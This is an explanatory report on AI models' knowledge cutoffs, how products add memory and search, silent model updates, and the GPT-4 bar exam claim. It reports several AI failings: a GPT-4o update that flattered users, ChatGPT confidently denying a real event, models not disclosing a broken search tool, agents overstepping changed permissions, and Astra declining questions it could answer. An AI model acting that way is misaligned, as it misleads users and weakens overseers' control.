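The measured cutoff is four months later than the stated one for Sol and two months later for Astra. The measured and stated months match for Gemini and the two Claude models. Li and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's dates are relatively conservative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on how to test models' predictions, had already warned, with an example, that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

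Much of the difference between the measured and stated cutoffs comes from where one places the cutoff in a gradual decline in accuracy. The measured cutoff here is the month in which the decline ends. Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025, three months before its stated cutoff, and reached its lowest point in June 2026. The midpoint of the decline is around the end of February, close to OpenAI's date of 16 February.

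Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, used the midpoint. Shankar, a software developer and blogger, gave models an eight-option multiple-choice quiz about daily events listed on Wikipedia, and estimated a cutoff of about late February 2026 for the GPT-5.6 models. At the midpoint, the results from two quite different sets of questions therefore match each other and OpenAI's date. The month of Sol's low point is uncertain anyway, since only 32.9% of the repeated runs gave June.

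Astra's date is much firmer. Of the repeated runs, 97.4% gave June 2026, and the rest were within a month of it. June is the first month at the low level, so Astra still had some extra knowledge of May. This fits with OpenAI's web crawl ending in about May 2026. It also suggests that whatever OpenAI collected between then and early August added little knowledge of financial news.

According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic gives June 2026 as Haiku 5.5's reliable knowledge cutoff, but the model's accuracy on financial questions began to fall after October 2025. The fitted curve was halfway down by February 2026 and had reached the bottom by June. The stated cutoff therefore matches the end of the decline. A date marking the end of the model's best knowledge of this subject would be about eight months earlier.

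Shankar found something similar for Claude Opus 5. Its stated cutoff is May 2026, but its quiz answers seemed to show no more knowledge than those of earlier Claude models with a January 2026 cutoff. Questions about software package versions gave the same result. This is one person's experiment, and Shankar warns that some of the interpretation could be wrong. Still, Opus 5 users have reason to check its answers about early 2026.

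When a company states no cutoff date, outside estimates may be the best available. DeepSeek's EU summary for V4.1 gives only a date of May 2025 for some of the material and a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026. The measured cutoff of June 2026 is far more useful, and the repeated runs support it well.

The Qwen3.5 results are much weaker. Alibaba released the 122B and 397B models (named for their size in billions of weights) within about a week of each other, but their measured cutoffs are eight months apart. The 122B model's decline was long and uneven, and only 15.3% of the repeated runs reproduced its measured cutoff. Its range of possible dates includes the 397B model's entire range, so the two may well have the same cutoff. The smallest model, with 4 billion weights, showed no detectable decline over more than three years of questions. A model that knows little about a subject before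 its cutoff can show only a small decline after it.

### Possible sources of error

*FinCutBench* covers only finance, so the cutoffs it measures may not hold for other subjects. The cutoffs vary even within finance. Astra's measured cutoff was May 2026 for market-wide movements and July for economic data and policy. For Gemini, only the questions on economic data and policy showed a detectable decline, so the match with Google's stated date depends mainly on that category.

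The measured and stated cutoffs for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, span two and a half years. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on American economic data, share prices and interest rate decisions with known dates, and its accuracy fell to chance after the middle of 2021. On the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, its score dropped for events from February 2023 and again for events from September 2023. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. The training data may have covered major events of 2022 many times but included the month-end price of a particular share only once or twice. Anyone who needs a model to be current on a particular subject, such as tax law, should therefore test it on that subject.

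Random guessing has little effect on where the cutoff appears, because it gives 25% in every month and so raises the whole curve without moving the point where it falls. Harder questions in later months would be a bigger problem, because accuracy would then fall for reasons unrelated to training. Li and colleagues checked for this with four Qwen models released before any of the months in question. Between the first four and last four months of each comparison, these models' average accuracy fell by three to five percentage points. Sol's fell by 47 and Astra's by 50, so a change in difficulty can't explain much of their decline. Gemini's fell by only 10, so difficulty could explain a larger share of its decline.

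Informed guessing is harder to rule out. A model that knows May's inflation rate can often make a good guess at June's, which would make its knowledge seem to extend later than it does. Qian and colleagues found that for 47% of their numerical facts, a model could get the right answer by choosing the option closest to the previous month's value, so they left these facts out when they measured knowledge. Li and colleagues tried to exclude questions that a model could answer from older information. Three experts approved all 126 questions in a sample drawn from research reports, but they did not review the questions generated from market and economic data. Shankar thinks the curves decline gradually instead of dropping suddenly partly because models make good guesses about the near future, and partly because recent events have thinner coverage.

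As a further check, Li and colleagues asked models for the actual earnings per share of large American companies, without giving them options to choose from. Sol came close to the right figure 87% of the time for results published in the six months before its decline began, but only 31% of the time for results published after its measured cutoff. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the older models, went from 13% to 4% on the same questions. This is good evidence that Sol's decline is real, although it can't confirm the exact month. Once the researchers allowed for chance, Haiku 5.5's fall was no larger than the older model's.

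Companies also run most of these models on their own computers, where testers can't inspect them. Li and colleagues reached the GPT models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between 22 and 25 October 2026. They warn that OpenAI may later update a model without changing its name, so repeating the test could give a different date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a system prompt can also contain newer information than the weights. This probably didn't affect these results much, because a prompt would have to contain a great many market figures to raise the score. Hidden web search would be a more serious problem, but a model that could look up the answers would not have done so much worse on questions about the summer of 2026.

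### Asking the model

Models often give the wrong cutoff when asked, even though asking is much easier than testing them. In *LLMLagBench*, Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, although its score on the news questions did not drop until September 2023 and OpenAI's stated cutoff was later still.

A model can't look up its own training data, and its correct cutoff date may not be in its weights or its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced the source of a related answer, the current year, in OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. Before post-training, the model gave different years in response to different prompts. After post-training, it consistently gave 2023, the year that appeared most often in the post-training data. When they moved every year in that data forward by 200, the model answered 2223.

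A prompt can also change the model's answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained one version of OLMo 2 to expect a date in its system prompt. Naming a different year there changed the model's answer to that year in 94.6% of cases. The result of the grammar test almost never moved to the new year, because the prompt did not change what the model had learned in pre-training.

Shankar found that the date a model gives for today correlates fairly well with the date from the quiz. But the comparison had to leave out recent OpenAI models, because OpenAI adds the real date to every request that programmers send, so these models can give today's date correctly whatever their cutoff.

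Another method is to ask the model whether it knows the answer to each question. Li and colleagues did this by adding "I don't know" to the four options on 1,800 questions from January to September 2026. Astra chose "I don't know" 96.4% of the time. When it had to pick one of the four answers, it got 53.8% right.

Astra scored 53.8% when forced to choose. If it had known nothing about the questions it had declined, it would have scored about 28%, by guessing 25% of them correctly and getting credit for the few it had answered. It must therefore have got about half of the declined questions right. A tester who took "I don't know" literally would wrongly conclude that Astra knew almost nothing about 2026.

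This caution makes the model's statements about its knowledge a poor way to find the cutoff, though it is not necessarily a fault. When Astra answered, it was right 98.4% of the time, and most users would rather have no answer than one with a 50% chance of being wrong. It is also easier to recognise the right figure among four than to produce it unaided.

Qian and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5. It answered 76% of the harder-to-guess facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts in the full set. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, it almost never claimed to know the outcomes, but its accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3.3 erred in the other direction. It still claimed to know financial facts from the seven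 quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Always assuming that a model knows more than it claims therefore won't correct for the error.

Models are also unreliable when they check answers they have already given. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 models judge whether their own answers were correct. The largest model judged correctly at least about 80% of the time on material from its training data, but only slightly more than half the time on events after its release. The questions about later events were unusually difficult because the researchers had kept only those that the models consistently got wrong in an earlier test. The smallest model did better on later events than on its training data, so the pattern may not hold for models of every size.

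A model's internal activity may provide better evidence. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to identify which changeable facts, such as who leads a government or coaches a team, had changed since a model's cutoff. Methods based on the model's uncertainty did no better than chance, because a model can name a former office-holder with full confidence. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one between 80% and 93% of the time. Like perplexity, this method requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer could use it on Claude or GPT.

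## What it means that a model does not learn after release or has no internet access

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 generally lacks knowledge of events after September 2021 and "does not learn from its experience". The report's introduction also lists the second limit, alongside the model's tendency to make up facts and its limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Neither passage defines learning or experience.

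The statement is true of the model's weights, which OpenAI fixes at release. But most people use a model through a product such as ChatGPT, which can save notes about a user, search the web and switch to a newer model. Anyone who applies OpenAI's statement to the whole product will underestimate what it can do. The opposite mistake, which is probably more common, is to see ChatGPT remember a user's name or quote this morning's news and conclude that the model has learned.

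### What happens to a correction

Suppose ChatGPT tells a user that her town's swimming pool opens at nine, and she replies that it has opened at seven since the spring. The table shows where her correction could still have an effect.

| | Rest of the conversation | Her later conversations | Other people's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | Yes, unless the product drops or shortens it | No | No |
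| Saved memory | Yes | Yes, if the product saved the fact and supplies it again | No |
| New version of the model under the same name | Only through the text | Only through saved memory | No, unless the new training data included the right time |
| Later model trained on conversations | Does not apply | Possibly | Possibly |

The correction works within the conversation because the software gives the model the earlier messages, including the right time, along with each new one. The model's weights haven't changed, so it will probably answer nine again in a new conversation.

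Text in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. For several of the tests in the GPT-4 report, OpenAI put solved examples before the question, using five for MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and ten for HellaSwag (a test of everyday common sense). GPT-4 may well have learned something, in the ordinary sense of the word, from those examples. But the effect lasts only while they are in the prompt, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement.

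A correction can also disappear during a long conversation. When the text outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or summarise the older part. OpenAI acknowledges that in long coding sessions each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. For Astra, OpenAI changed its coding tool Codex so that the model can keep notes as it works and search the earlier text for anything the notes omit, but this does not change the model's weights.

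On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched agents that it calls dots. A dot runs on Astra, has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and follows up on tasks by email, text message and Slack. Its memory of a job is stored outside the model, so a dot could easily seem to learn on the job even though the model itself does not.

OpenAI tested how well dots adjust when something changes partway through a task, such as when somebody withdraws a permission. The dots passed 45 of 49 trials, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. They did less well in a second test, where each dot worked through a series of related tasks and what it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user pointing this out. OpenAI found moderate oversteps in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. One example OpenAI gives is carrying information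 from one task into an unrelated one. An agent that retains more information from earlier tasks may therefore have more chances to misapply it.

Saved memory works similarly but lasts longer. The product stores a short note, such as "The user's local pool opens at seven", and adds it to the prompt in later conversations. If the user deletes the note, the model's answer goes back to nine. Her neighbour gets the answer nine even while the note exists, because the note belongs to the user's account.

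OpenAI's safety context feature also carries some information between conversations. It combines warning signs from several of them so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully to a user who may be at risk of self-harm. The model's weights are the same for every user, although a person who notices the change in tone could think the model had come to know them.

### New versions under an old name

A developer can also replace a model's weights without changing its name. Programmers can often avoid this by choosing a fixed snapshot, but ChatGPT users generally get whichever version OpenAI is running at the time. A user who finds that the model has become better or worse at something may be using a different version.

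In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured such a change by giving the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which was enough to make a program fail the test. The drop in working programs is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but good evidence that software built on the March version could have stopped working in June.

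On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that the model had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days for this reason. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem. The model had in a sense learned from its users, but it did so in a separate round of training, and OpenAI then released the result to everyone at once.

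An update can also affect abilities that the developer wasn't trying to change. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, to improve how it responds to people in distress. In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% with the August version to 44% with the October one, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These differences are small and could be noise.

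In August 2026, OpenAI was running two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an update that would make the model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. The update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), calls the new version "August" and the older one "July". Ordinary ChatGPT conversations moved to the August version, while Codex and a part of ChatGPT called Work stayed with July. A subscriber who asked GPT-5.6 Sol the same question in an ordinary conversation and in Work could therefore get answers from different weights.

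Published scores can be harder to interpret because a model's name and score don't always identify what OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 54.0 on the HealthBench test for clinicians in the August card, but 60.5 on the same test in Astra's system card. The two scores may come from different versions of the model, or from different levels of reasoning effort, since OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest settings. OpenAI notes in Astra's card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

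The practice has continued with the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to both.

These updates probably have nothing to do with the swimming pool. If the model starts to give the right time, the cause could be a saved note, a web search or newer training data. To check whether the answer comes from training, the user would have to ask in a new conversation with memory and search switched off. Even then, a correct answer wouldn't prove that the model was trained on her correction, since the pool may have put its new hours on its website.

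### Training on users' conversations

Her correction can reach the weights only if OpenAI uses the conversation to train a model. In the EU summary for Astra, OpenAI said it trained the model on users' interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and Codex, but not on their interactions with Astra itself. The data from those other products includes text, images, audio and video.

The date of the form probably reconciles the two answers, which look contradictory because people use Astra through ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the form on 2 September 2026, the day before the release, when almost nobody outside the company had used Astra. The ChatGPT conversations in the training data would therefore have been with earlier models. If the user had corrected GPT-5.6 in July, her message could have been part of Astra's training, but a correction she gave Astra in October could only affect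 a later version or model.

The answers are harder to interpret for later versions of Astra, which the form also covers. Since September, many ChatGPT conversations have been with Astra. If OpenAI trained an updated Astra on them, the "no" would no longer be accurate, and a reader of the form couldn't tell whether this had happened.

Even if the conversation became training data, the model might not learn the new time. OpenAI filters the data to reduce personal information, and the filter might remove a message about somebody's local pool. Older web pages could still give nine o'clock, and one message would probably make little difference because a model can favour an old version of a fact that appears more often, as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia.

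A private letter could also become training data for a later model. OpenAI says its filters reduce personal information but doesn't promise that they remove all of it. For someone with such a letter, the opt-out setting therefore matters more than the statement that the model doesn't learn.

Corrections can also influence a later model through testing. OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users flagged factual errors. It gives these to each new model and records whether the answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that Astra learned the corrections, since a model with better general knowledge would also avoid many of the errors.

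OpenAI also used people's requests this way in 2023, to compare GPT-4 with its predecessor. It took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or its API and asked paid reviewers which model's answer they preferred. The reviewers preferred GPT-4's answer for 70.2% of the prompts.

Developers can update a model's weights in response to users' actions in much less time than a release cycle. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company recorded which suggestions people accepted, trained the model on those choices, and released a new version within about two hours. Each version was fixed, although the frequent updates must have made the model seem to a programmer almost as if it learned from use. Because each version was trained on the choices of all Cursor's users together,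 a programmer who rejected a suggestion had no guarantee that the next version would stop making it.

### Search as part of the product

GPT-4 had no access to the web when OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI tested a browsing feature with some ChatGPT users later that year and launched ChatGPT search in October 2024. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025. By January 2026, every major chatbot company was advertising some way around the limits of fixed training data, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

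Searching the web does not change the model's weights. When a question seems to need a search, the model writes a query, ordinary software runs it, and the product adds text from the results to the prompt. The model then answers with that text in its prompt, much as it does with the user's correction. The text does not carry over to the next conversation, so the product has to search again.

The model's answer therefore depends on whether a search took place. Companies don't run one for every question, because searching costs money and slows the answer down. Automated systems use a question's wording and context to determine whether it needs fresh information. CJR notes that companies don't disclose how these systems work, and that the systems probably change all the time. In its marketing, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask".

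For agents that can run commands, internet access also depends on the computer they use. Developers often want to keep an agent offline, such as during a risky test. OpenAI describes network controls meant to stop a compromised research system from reaching the internet. For such agents, "no internet access" describes a security measure that can fail, rather than a limit on what the model can do.

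### A real event that ChatGPT denied

On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time that day, *Wired* asked several AI assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since most people use those, and also asked Perplexity, a search product built on language models.

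ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It blamed the user's supposed confusion on things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation, according to the *Wired* article, which Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quotes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also rejected the premise and said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Marcus adds that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

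Claude's answer best shows what went wrong. Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, reported in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* that Claude first said it had no information about such an invasion and that none had happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025. It then ran a search, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly. Claude drew on its weights for the first part of the answer and on search results in the prompt for the second.

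*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it tested. CJR disagreed. Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got a correct answer, based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had been inconsistent about when to search. They argued that if a company advertises live search, failing to use it for a simple question about the news is a product defect.

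CJR is probably right about the cause. The cutoff explains why the weights contained nothing about the raid, but search could have supplied the missing information. Claude's ten sources show that plenty was available that morning. Perplexity's explanation to *Wired* also pointed to how its system handled the question, which the system had flagged as "likely fraud". CJR took this to mean that the system had devoted less computing power to the question.

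The case shows that the failure happened but not how often it happens, because it includes only a handful of answers and the same question can get different answers on different occasions. OpenAI may also have adjusted its search system between the two dates.

ChatGPT treated its lack of information about the event as evidence that nothing had happened. It could have said that it had no information and that the event might be too recent for it, so the cutoff and the missing search don't fully explain the denial. A confident denial is especially harmful with breaking news because, CJR's researchers worry, it may persuade people that a true report tricked them.

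### OpenAI's broken search test

OpenAI tests for a related failure in its Broken Search Tool evaluation, which checks whether a model discloses that its search tool is unavailable. Without that disclosure, a user would have no reason to suspect that the answer came from the model's weights alone, and might take an old price or office-holder for a current one.

When OpenAI released Astra, it reported only the tenfold difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. It later updated the test slightly and published failure rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of almost 50. This ratio is a poor summary because Astra's rate is so low. One more failure by Astra in every hundred tasks would reduce it from 49 to 30. The percentages are much more useful to a user because they show that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in more than three-quarters of the tasks, while Astra almost never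 failed to mention it.

GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model in the new family, failed about a sixteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put GPT-6 Sol's failure rate near 5%. The smallest model improved less, with GPT-6 Luna failing just over a third as often as GPT-5.6 Luna.

OpenAI repeated the test for dots because dots can work on a task for a long time. It gave Astra a simulated time limit and a clock. The failure rate was 3.0% with four minutes, 3.3% with either thirty minutes or four hours, and 2.5% with a year. More time evidently didn't make Astra more likely to hide the problem.

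OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions it adds in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to discourage deceptive answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol may do better in those products than 77.8% suggests. Products that other companies build on the model may lack those instructions, and the results could be a better guide to what those companies' customers would see.

The test also covers only part of what went wrong in January, because it measures whether a model reports that it couldn't search. ChatGPT's search worked well enough two days after the raid, and the problem was probably that the system hadn't used it. Astra could score perfectly on Broken Search Tool and still answer a question about this morning's news from memory. A test for that failure would have to leave the search tool working, ask about events after the cutoff, and count how often the model answers without searching.

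### What current release documents tell readers

One sentence in the "Limitations" section of the GPT-4 report covered both the model's knowledge cutoff and its lack of learning after release. Recent documents from the largest developers are much longer, but a reader may have to work out the same two facts about each model from several places.

The data and training section of OpenAI's Astra system card does not mention learning after release or internet access. It describes how OpenAI filters data and how the model learns to reason, and a newcomer could easily take the second description to mean that the model keeps learning after release. The test in which search is broken implies that Astra depends on a tool for current information. OpenAI's page for programmers gives the knowledge cutoff and lists web search among the tools, and the EU form covers training on users' conversations. A reader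 could piece together from these three documents what OpenAI stated in one sentence in 2023.

Google's longest recent document of this kind, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is similar. The headings in roughly its first ninety pages cover misuse, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and related safeguards, but not the age of the model's knowledge, its access to the web or whether it learns from use. This is partly because the report is meant to assess severe risks. Google put the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash in a separate model card.

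Anthropic is more explicit about current information. Its documentation, as quoted by CJR, describes the search tool as giving Claude access to content "beyond its knowledge cutoff", which implies that Claude lacks such content without the tool. Anthropic also works around this limit in its own product. The system prompt that Willison published gave Opus 5 news from after its training data cutoff without changing its weights.

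Developers may have dropped the plain statements because they no longer fit the products. "This model has no internet access" would confuse someone who had just watched ChatGPT search the web. But the statements are still correct for the model alone, which is what many companies buy access to. If a company builds a customer-service assistant on Astra without connecting search or memory, the assistant has both limits that OpenAI described for GPT-4.

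## Exam scores as evidence of ability

The best-known claim in OpenAI's GPT-4 report is that the model passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". American law graduates take the bar exam to become lawyers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored in the bottom 10%. The claim is easy to understand, but its meaning depends on how OpenAI and its partners ran and graded the exam, and on who the other test takers were.

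### How OpenAI gave GPT-4 an exam

The main table of exam results in the GPT-4 Technical Report has 34 rows, from school-leaving exams to wine theory. For most of them, OpenAI used the latest official papers that were publicly available, or practice papers from study guides it had bought. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. A minority of the questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI also scored it without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

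In multiple-choice sections, OpenAI first showed GPT-4 sample questions from a similar exam, with correct answers and explanations. The model then wrote an explanation for each new question, which determined the letter it chose. OpenAI obtained most of these exams in pairs, refined its method on one and ran the other once for the final score. This is good practice, because a tester who adjusts the prompts on the final exam can end up choosing those that happened to score best.

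GPT-4 answered each written question only once. For exams that judge writing quality, one or two outside contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the answers. OpenAI marked the other written answers itself, using the official guidelines. It also replaced any pictures in the written questions with descriptions, so whoever described a graph may have partly interpreted it for the model.

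OpenAI then had to convert the marks into official scores, often with unofficial tools such as a chart from a test-preparation website. For the multiple-choice parts of the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, it used this formula:

score = 130 + 40 × (share of questions answered correctly)

GPT-4's 163 in the quantitative section therefore means that it got about 82% of the questions right.

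The last step was to look up the percentile, which is the percentage of test takers who scored lower. This can be imprecise when an exam has few grades. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit, have only five. About 15% of pupils get the top grade of 5 in biology, so GPT-4's 5 could put it anywhere from the 85th percentile to the 100th. OpenAI used the lower end of such ranges in its chart.

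### Strong and weak results

The table shows some of the best and worst results, with percentiles in brackets.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 (about 10th) |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
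| US biology olympiad semifinal | 87 of 150 (99th to 100th) | 43 (31st to 33rd) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd to 59th) | 1 (0th to 7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 (8th to 22nd) |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest | 60 of 150 (45th to 66th) | 30 (4th to 8th) |
| AMC 10, for younger pupils | 30 of 150 (6th to 12th) | 36 (10th to 19th) |
| Codeforces, a programming contest site | Rating of 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

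GPT-4 improved greatly on some exams but not at all on those that mainly test writing. It also did worse on the AMC 10 than on the harder AMC 12. It scored 30 on the AMC 10, which is the average score for blind guessing on 25 questions with five options each and six points per correct answer.

GPT-4's Codeforces rating is an average of very different results, though it looks like a steady level of skill. OpenAI took ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed the model ten attempts at every problem. For each contest, it ran 100 simulations, each time calculating the rating the model would settle at if it kept performing as it had in that simulation. In about half of the simulations GPT-4 solved nothing, which gave it a rating of zero. Its best contest gave a rating of about 1,300.

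### The score on the bar exam

The bar exam result got the most attention, although OpenAI's report explains very little about it. OpenAI's partners at Casetext, a legal AI company, and CodeX, a Stanford research centre, ran the exam. Their paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), gives GPT-4's score as 297, one point lower than in OpenAI's report. Most states that use the exam require 270 or less to pass.

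Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of these correctly, while students on the exam maker's practice platform averaged 68%. It scored highest in contract law, at 88.1%, but did worse than the students in torts and constitutional law.

This part of the score has held up well. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, ran the questions 50 times, and GPT-4 got an average of 75.6% right. It got 70.9% when Martínez only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included several solved examples. On the exam's own scale, those results are about 150 and 164 points out of 200.

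The other half of the exam consists of six essays and two practical tasks, such as writing a legal memo from a file of documents. Katz and colleagues lightly reworded these questions and gave them to GPT-4 one part at a time. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on grades. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is generally a pass. It made some clear mistakes, for instance about how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust.

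Martínez objects that the grading of GPT-4's bar exam essays differed from official grading in several ways. Official graders have a detailed marking scheme for each question. They are also trained, and they first grade 30 practice essays, without knowing who wrote them, to make sure that they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers published by state bars, and nobody outside the bars knows what grades those samples received. The two graders also knew that a model had written the answers they were grading. Other lawyers who looked at selected answers gave the same grades or higher, but they had no official marking scheme either.

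Katz and colleagues also converted written grades into points differently from bar examiners. They took the grade as a share of the maximum, so 4.2 out of 6 became 140 out of 200. Bar examiners rescale the written grades to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores, so the same 4.2 would be worth more in a year when other candidates wrote poor essays. Rescaling could have raised or lowered GPT-4's score.

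None of this makes it likely that GPT-4 failed. With 157 points from the multiple-choice questions, it needed 113 from the written half to reach 270, which is an average grade of about 3.4. For it to have failed, the graders would have had to grade every answer 0.8 too high. Martínez also thinks the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to change the conclusion that it passed.

The percentile is much more sensitive because so many candidates score near the middle. Martínez estimates that scoring nine points lower on the written half, or about a quarter of a grade, would drop GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers of that half.

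### Top 10% of which test takers?

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, does not publish percentiles. OpenAI's report lists its sources for other exams' percentiles, but Martínez checked them and found nothing about the bar exam. OpenAI's bar exam percentile probably came from a footnote in Katz and colleagues' March 2023 draft, which used a chart from "a recent exam administration" to put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. The chart came from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

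February is an unusual time to take the bar exam. Most graduates take it in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters tend to score lower, so GPT-4 ranks higher among February candidates than among July ones. Martínez calculated its percentile for four groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
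|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes these groups' full results. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve around an average of 287.6. To find the curve's spread (its standard deviation, σ), Martínez used the pass mark and first-time pass rate in New York:

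σ = (pass mark − 287.6) / z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the share of people who failed. The published results imply a standard deviation, σ, of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the average and higher than 62% of first-time scores.

About 31% of first-time scores on this curve are below 270, the usual pass mark. Removing them gives GPT-4's position among the people who passed:

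(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as the 48th percentile, which is what the paper's detailed table lists for a score of 300.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed later students' learning. Neither reason deals with the repeaters. In the July chart, a candidate needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile, over 20 more than GPT-4 scored. The pandemic would have had to lower scores a great deal to close that gap. The main text of their final version compares GPT-4 with the pass marks and the average student, and gives no percentile.

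Martínez is probably right about the comparison group. "Top 10% of test takers" suggests a comparison with typical candidates, and GPT-4 was somewhat above average among them. The comparison with people who passed is less useful than it looks, because candidates have little reason to aim well above the pass mark. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is just as impressive in Martínez's figures, since GPT-3.5 falls to about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers.

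### What the same score implies about a person and a model

Suppose GPT-4 really had beaten 90% of typical candidates. It still wouldn't follow that it was a better lawyer than most of them.

A bar exam tests only a small part of what lawyers do. Examiners never see a candidate calm an angry client or notice that a contract lacks a clause. They assume that people who do well on the exam will mostly do well at the rest of the job, which is reasonable because in people the same education and general ability contribute to both. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues more generally that a test score is meaningless by itself and that only the inferences one can make from it matter. An examiner disqualifies someone who has stolen the answers, however many they get right, because the score no longer supports a conclusion about their ability.

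A model may do well on an exam without having the other skills that a person with the same score would usually have. GPT-4 got 77% on the theory questions for the Advanced Sommelier exam. A person with that score has almost certainly tasted a great deal of wine and could recommend a bottle from experience, but GPT-4 has never tasted any. GPT-4 also scored in the top 1% on GRE Verbal but got a 2 in AP English Literature, a combination that would be rare in a person.

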